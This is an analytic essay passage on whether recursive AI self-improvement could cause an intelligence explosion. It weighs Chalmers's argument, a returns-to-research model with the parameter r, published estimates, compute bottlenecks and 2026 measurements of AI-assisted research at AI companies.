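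I. J. Good wrote that once machines could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that this may not happen, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or some part of the process may hold back the rest.

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument more carefully in *The Singularity* (2010). He wrote "AI" for a machine at the human level, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one that is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs as follows:

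1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon afterwards.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon afterwards.
4. So, before too long, there will be AI++.

Each premise assumes that nothing intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

The third premise involves the loop that Good described. If people can build a machine slightly better than themselves at designing machines, that machine should be able to build one slightly better than itself, and so on. If each step raised intelligence by 10%, it would more than double in eight steps. But Chalmers recognised that this requires each gain in intelligence to bring a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. If the first step brought a gain of 10%, the second 5%, the third 2.5% and so on, intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above its starting level.

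Chalmers thought there was little reason to expect diminishing returns so soon after AI reaches the human level. He may be right, but that depends on facts about AI research that nobody can work out from the definitions.

### A model with one unknown

In a simple model of AI progress, AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computer chips, and they work at a speed proportional to their capability. How their capability grows then depends on how strongly returns to research diminish. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, measure this with r, the number of times AI software doubles in capability each time the total research effort so far doubles.

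Doubling capability once then requires the total effort so far to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. Since the systems have also become twice as fast, the time each doubling takes, compared with the one before, is

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months. In the last column, the system starts at the historical pace of human research, and the learner absorbs results at 25 times that pace.

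| r | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Growth | When the system outpaces the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | speeds up | after about 33 months |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | steady doubling | after about 56 months |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | slows down | after 24 years |

When r is 2, the steps shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to about 41 months:

12 / (1 − 0.707) ≈ 41.

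Capability passes a thousand times its starting level shortly before month 40 and a million times about a day before the end. No real system could grow this way, because physical limits on computation would break the pattern long before then. The model reaches infinity because it assumes that r never changes. Genewein and colleagues note that in finite systems, this kind of growth typically slows well before such a point and follows an S-shaped curve, but that nobody knows where the slowdown would begin for AI research. Eth and Davidson agree that r must eventually fall to zero, but see no good reason to think the limit is just above the level of the first systems that can do all AI research.

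Even in the slowest case in the table, the system eventually outpaces the learner. People could therefore fall behind without an intelligence explosion, though one would make this happen much sooner.

Progress can be fast for a while even as it slows. Eth and Davidson suggest that software might be doubling every month by the time AI systems can do all AI research. If r were 0.7, the first five doublings would take about 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so capability would grow 32-fold in ten months. They think this is roughly how much leading systems were improving each year when they wrote, but the growth would start from systems that were already extremely capable.

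### Is research getting harder too quickly?

François Chollet gave a well-known argument against an intelligence explosion in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He pointed out that science is already a self-improving system, because it produces tools and knowledge that help scientists do more science. Yet he thought scientific progress was roughly linear, even though the number of scientists had grown exponentially. He judged, for example, that physics advanced about as much from 1900 to 1950 as from 1950 to 2000. He thought progress had not sped up because the easiest discoveries come first, larger fields are harder to coordinate, and each generation has more to learn before it can contribute. He expected self-improving AI to face the same obstacles.

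On his blog, Boaz Barak agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone is usually not enough for a person to change history. But he thought scientific progress had been accelerating because people use science to do more science. For example, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build better computers. He also thought that simulating a large population of merely average people at high speed would accelerate discovery.

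They share no unit of progress, so their disagreement is partly about what to count. Progress since 1900 may look steady when measured by fundamental theories, but it has accelerated enormously when measured by the calculations a dollar can buy. Chollet's comparison with science is also imperfect, because scientists' tools improved but their brains hardly did. Educating a scientist still takes about 20 years, while a company can copy an improved AI researcher the same day.

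Nicholas Bloom and colleagues used narrower measures in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), comparing research effort with results in several industries. They found that each further improvement took more work. They estimated that doubling the density of computer chips every two years had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

This is strong evidence that research gets harder, but an explosion only requires each doubling to take less than twice as much effort as the one before. The 18-fold increase in effort is a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about 21 times over the same four decades, so r is about 5. Eth and Davidson cite estimates of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for the chips used in AI, though they warn that these may be too high. Chip density never exploded because companies had to hire more people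 to do the research, and the number of researchers did not grow in proportion to the speed of the chips.

*Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), by the philosopher David Thorstad, collects several objections to the idea of an intelligence explosion, including the difficulty of finding new ideas, bottlenecks, and physical constraints. Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs much better evidence than its defenders have supplied. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess programs and weather forecasts.

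Thorstad is right that the burden of proof lies with those who predict an intelligence explosion. His evidence about linear gains is harder to interpret, because it depends on the scale used to measure them. If a chess program's Elo rating rises at a steady rate, its progress is linear on that scale, but the ratio of its expected score to a fixed opponent's grows exponentially. The useful measure for judging whether an explosion is likely is how much a better system speeds up the next round of research.

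### Published estimates of r

Eth and Davidson draw on estimates of r by the research group Epoch AI, which compared the growth of algorithmic efficiency in several fields with the number of researchers. Epoch's central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under fixed constraints) and 3.5 for programs that solve a certain type of logic puzzle.

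Eth and Davidson adjust these figures for other kinds of software improvement, which gives a range of roughly 1 to 4 for AI research as a whole. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more and more computing power for their experiments, while this scenario keeps hardware fixed. The final range includes both the explosion and the slowdown in the table.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also found that estimates for three areas of AI fell on both sides of 1. They consider an explosion hard to rule out but say the estimates rely on very imperfect measures of research effort and results. A commenter on a related paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, complained that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five laboratory employees, and worried that readers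 would mistake a formal presentation for evidence. That concern is fair and applies to this whole literature, including the table above, whose figures follow exactly from assumptions that nobody has confirmed.

### Experiments, chips and training time

The model also leaves out everything research needs besides thinking. AI researchers usually have to test new ideas by training AI systems, which takes computing power. According to an estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

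Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms let each experiment use less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Automated researchers might choose their experiments better, find errors before running them, and stop each one as soon as the result is clear.

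But some algorithms may only help if computing power also increases. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals computing power multiplied by either algorithm quality or computing power, whichever is smaller. If computing power stays at 100, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Further improvements in the algorithms add nothing until computing power increases. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for larger models. One possible reason is that researchers have had little incentive to look for methods that work without more computing power.

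Training a leading model can take months, which would also slow the loop. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use part of each improvement to shorten training. For example, if algorithms became 30 times as efficient, a company could train a new model in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective computation.

AI may also help with only some parts of the work. Suppose two necessary processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI research makes one of them a thousand times cheaper. The total cost falls by slightly less than half, and progress then stalls until someone improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts".

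For similar reasons, they think a self-sustaining acceleration in the near term is more likely in narrow capabilities than in broad ones, probably concentrated in software, games, mathematics and other areas where machines can check results quickly. In many of these areas, people can also check results they don't understand, as they did with the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. People's understanding might therefore fall behind first in the areas where they can best verify what the machines produce.

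Other feedback loops involve money and politics. Better AI systems bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, although building data centres takes longer than changing software. Opposition can also slow this loop. Developers in the United States cancelled at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local protests.

In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two researchers who co-wrote the paper say the evidence for any of these obstacles is not overwhelming, so they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

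### Where measurements stand at the end of 2026

METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. "Time Horizon 1.1" (METR, January 2026) put the horizon at about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. It estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, and later estimates by other groups put the doubling time at about four months.

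METR says in "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026) that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons longer than 16 hours. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours, so the chart cannot show whether progress has sped up since then.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, still has room to rise. The highest score was about 126 in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 ("GPT-6 Astra", Epoch AI, September 2026). Growth sped up in 2024 and has since been fairly steady at around 14 points a year. This progress is rapid but not a visible explosion, and companies were also using far more chips and staff each year. A self-sustaining acceleration, as Cunningham and colleagues define it, would continue even if those inputs stopped growing.

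AI companies' own figures show that their researchers rely on AI much more than they used to. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that people at the company wrote code by hand until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and later gave whole files to AI agents. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports from the same account that Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company released a preview of its coding agent. Each engineer adds about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

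The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 by late August, according to a chart that Willison (2026) describes. OpenAI also said that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months, in a statement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues.

Most of these figures measure how much companies use AI or how much code it writes, rather than how much faster research goes. Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Even if that estimate were right, research as a whole would speed up less. If engineering takes half of a project's time and becomes four times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic has reported no sustained twofold acceleration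 in its overall progress.

Cunningham and colleagues combine such figures into a rough test, in which progress becomes self-sustaining if the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The first is the return to research, which corresponds to r in the simple model. They set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. The second, which is the least certain, is how much one more point on Epoch's index increases effective research effort. The third is how much better algorithms raise the index, which they put at about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. With these values, progress becomes self-sustaining if each additional point increases effective research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

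The paper estimates the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If engineers became four times as productive between the two models, productivity rose about 9% per point, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. At 15% per point, productivity would have risen roughly tenfold.

By this estimate, the loop was not strong enough to sustain itself. But the 9% is an average over a period that began when AI tools gave engineers little or no clear benefit, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. They describe the calculation as very rough. It may be most useful for showing what AI companies should measure, such as how much faster research goes with a new model than with the previous one. The evidence so far suggests that self-sustaining acceleration has not begun, but it doesn't show how close it might be.

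### Capability and incomprehensibility

None of these trend lines measures whether AI systems are becoming harder to understand. A model with a time horizon of 16 hours can complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, so most of what it produces is work that people could have done themselves. Its score on Epoch's index could double without its answers becoming harder to understand. Similarly, Tetlock's superforecasters greatly outperformed other people using methods that anyone could follow.

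More output can reduce understanding even when each piece is ordinary. An engineer who adds eight times as much code as she did in 2024, with the same number of hours to read it, has an eighth as much time for each line. She may no longer be able to explain how the whole program works, although she could explain any part of it after studying it.

Researchers could measure whether machine discoveries are becoming harder for people to understand. Each year they could give specialists the best available explanations of a sample of important discoveries, and record how many hours the specialists needed to be able to explain each one themselves and apply it to new cases. If the hours per discovery stayed the same while the number of discoveries grew, people would be falling behind only because discoveries were arriving faster. If the hours kept rising for discoveries of similar importance, the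 discoveries themselves would be getting harder to learn. Any that nobody had learned after many years would be worth examining as possible examples of cognitive closure.

Nobody has published such a series, and the machine proofs of 2026 show no clear trend. Radziwiłł said he soon found a very short version of one of them, but specialists had to rely on the computer for the hardest step of the full Riemann proof.
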